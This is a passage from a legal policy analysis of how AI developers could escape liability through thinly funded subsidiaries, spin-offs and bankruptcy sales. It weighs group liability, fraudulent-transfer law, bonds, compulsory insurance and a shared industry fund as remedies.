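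A stronger version would make a parent liable for harm from any AI system that its subsidiary releases, whatever the parent's motive, if the parent supplied the model or takes most of the profit. This would set aside the limited liability that the Supreme Court protected in *Bestfoods*, but only for releasing AI systems. The objection is that it would discourage companies from entering risky but useful businesses. A parent that can pay for the harm would still enter any business whose profits exceeded its expected harm, so the rule would mainly deter businesses whose expected harm exceeds their profits. If most of the benefit goes to people outside the company, as Ramakrishnan believes, the rule could also deter businesses that do more good than harm.

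Both bills also cancelled any contract that shifted a developer's liability to someone else in return for using its products. A drafter who copies that provision should exempt indemnities between the buyer and seller of a business, because the two sides use them to help price the risk.

### Fraudulent-transfer law

American law already lets creditors recover assets that a company gave away to avoid paying them, which is how the government got its money from Anadarko. Creditors can win by proving that the company intended to hinder or cheat them. They don't need to prove intent if the company received too little in return and the transfer left it insolvent or with unreasonably little capital. The usual time limit is four years under state law and two under the federal bankruptcy code.

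This law does little to protect victims of rare disasters. Suppose the large technology company keeps the prescription model in a subsidiary and withdraws all but $25 million. In *In re Xonics Photochemical* (1988), the Seventh Circuit held that a company's possible debts should be discounted by the chance that they will come due. A 2 per cent chance of owing $1 billion then counts as $20 million, so the subsidiary is solvent with $5 million to spare. If the disaster happens, it can pay 2.5 per cent of the damages. Victims would have to argue that $25 million was unreasonably little capital, and a judge might not agree.

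A lawsuit to recover the money can also succeed too late. The Kerr-McGee settlement came more than eight years after Tronox first sold shares to the public. Where no rich parent is left to sue, plaintiffs who win may still collect nothing. "If the money is gone, the money is gone," said Kelli Norfleet, a bankruptcy lawyer, in Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026).

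A legislature could help by extending the time limit to ten years for AI developers and by testing a subsidiary's capital against the harm it could do. The second change would in effect be a minimum-asset rule, which a legislature could impose directly before release.

### Minimum assets, bonds and compulsory insurance

A minimum asset requirement would give a developer more to lose only if it had to keep the money. In the model of van 't Veld and colleagues, a firm that an accident could bankrupt pays out its spare cash at once, because anything it keeps may go to victims. A requirement that applied only on the day of release would achieve little if the developer could pay a dividend the next day.

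A bond avoids this because an outside company guarantees the payment, but the bond may be too small to cover the harm. Texas sets an oil company's bond by how many wells it has, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*, and critics there expect taxpayers to pay for plugging wells that bankrupt companies abandon. An AI bond based on the number of users would have the same flaw, since a model with few users could still help somebody build a weapon.

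Compulsory insurance has a precedent in environmental law. Katzman, in *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, describes how RCRA and Superfund required companies that handle hazardous chemicals to guarantee that they could pay for damage up to a set limit. The best evidence that such rules change behaviour comes from Texas, which in 2001 began requiring oil and gas producers to insure against damage they could not pay for themselves. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based premiums on a driller's ability to pay and its safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's records to measure the effects of the requirement.

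Once small oil and gas producers had to pay someone else in advance for their risk, their environmental results improved substantially and they produced less. Larger companies with better environmental records took over most of the lost production. Some expensive drilling stopped, and it may have done more harm than it was worth. This is what the theory of judgment-proof firms predicts. Small drillers had been taking risks partly because bankruptcy protected them.

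Insuring the full $1 billion would cost the hospital start-up $20 million plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The $5 million testing programme would halve the risk and cut that premium by about $10 million, so the start-up would now pay for the testing. But the insurer will cut the premium only if it can verify that the testing was done and reduced the risk. An insurer can count a driller's spills and unplugged wells, but a new general-purpose model has almost no accident record.

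Full cover is also unavailable for the largest disasters, as Anthropic told its investors. Trout therefore argues for a narrow insurance requirement, covering only catastrophes at a few major developers, rather than a broad one that would allow shallow cover for routine risks. He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers wholly owned by the company they insure. A captive with little capital would leave the liability in another empty company.

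Trout thinks insurance works best where the law makes one party liable regardless of fault and protects everyone else, as nuclear law does by making the power-station operator liable. That conflicts with a successor rule, which adds parties who can be sued. A drafter who adopts his scheme would need to exclude acquirers and parent companies from the protection, or the insurance would replace the pressure on acquirers instead of supporting it.

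Compulsory cover would also drive some small developers out of business. That helped in Texas because the larger companies had better records. Nobody has shown that larger AI companies are safer than smaller ones, so a legislature should base the required cover on what a product can do. A prescription checker might need $250 million of cover, and a model that only sorts photographs might need none.

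### Making developers pay for each other

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a fund of last resort for catastrophes. If a frontier developer caused more harm than it could pay for, all the others would cover the rest. The fund would resemble the state guaranty associations that pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, under a formula that might use its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

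Friedman expects developers to watch one another once they share liability. They might agree on safety standards, share tools for keeping models under control, or form a joint insurer, as many large American law firms have done. He suggests an explicit exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate.

One objection is that developers will take more risks if their rivals pay for the consequences. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company spend everything it has before the others pay anything. He worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety discovery, or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire its staff and technology. He also considers having the others start paying at a fixed dollar threshold, with the responsible company repaying them over time. He adds that the current system also encourages recklessness, but the public bears the losses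 and can do little to prevent it.

Two other objections are harder to answer. Rival developers guard their models closely, so they may be poor at monitoring one another even if they want to. The inputs to the formula mostly measure size, so a careful large company could owe more than a careless small one. Friedman also concedes that the proposal has little effect if courts rarely find developers liable.

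Shell companies would also distort the scheme. Suppose a developer with a 20 per cent share of the fund releases a model through a subsidiary with $50 million in assets, and the model causes $10 billion of harm. The subsidiary pays its $50 million and the fund owes the remaining $9.95 billion. The parent's share of that is $1.99 billion, far more than it would owe today if courts upheld the corporate veil. But its rivals pay almost $8 billion for a release that only the parent profited from. The fund should therefore start paying only after the whole corporate group has run out of money.

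### What the successor rule cannot do without

| Escape route | Liability for the whole corporate group | Fraudulent-transfer law | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinly funded subsidiary | Closes it | Little use if the subsidiary never had money | Pays up to the limit |
| Independent contractor | No help | No help | Pays up to the limit |
| Affiliate abroad | Helps if the parent has assets in the country | Little use | Pays only if hosts and resellers must check for cover |
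| Spin-off | Helps only if the former parent stays liable | Helps if creditors sue in time | Pays up to the limit |
| Sale to a weak owner | Helps only if the seller stays liable | No help if the price was fair | Pays if the new owner must also be insured |
| Bankruptcy split | Helps if the judge lets suits against the parent continue | Helps, though Texas law is an obstacle | Pays up to the limit |
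| Free-and-clear sale | Reaches the seller's parent, not the buyer | No help if the price was fair | Pays up to the limit |

Compulsory insurance is the only measure that works against nearly every way of leaving the liability in an empty company, because the insurer still owes the money after the developer has closed, divided or sold its business. States can also require it without Congress changing bankruptcy law. If a legislature adds only one thing to a successor rule, it should be compulsory insurance, with substantial cover and a ban on captive insurers, which are owned by the companies they insure.

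The next provision should make corporate groups liable for harm done by their subsidiaries. Without it, a large company can avoid the successor rule by buying a start-up through an empty subsidiary, which is cheaper than inspecting the start-up or bargaining over its price. The provision should also keep sellers and former parents liable for harm done before they left. Keeping them liable for five years would match the period suggested earlier for investors. Hansmann and Kraakman thought compulsory insurance and easier veil piercing were both worse than making shareholders pay, but a legislature is much more likely to pass either than to end limited liability.

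Longer time limits for fraudulent-transfer suits would be useful but not essential, since they mostly matter after the other protections have failed. The shared fund is worth considering for catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover, but a successor rule does not depend on it. Free-and-clear bankruptcy sales would remain the largest gap in a state law. A buyer could avoid uninsured claims by waiting for a developer to fail and buying the business in bankruptcy, as bidders for Character Technologies can now. Congress could close the gap by providing that a sale order does not cancel claims for death or injury from an AI system the buyer keeps selling.
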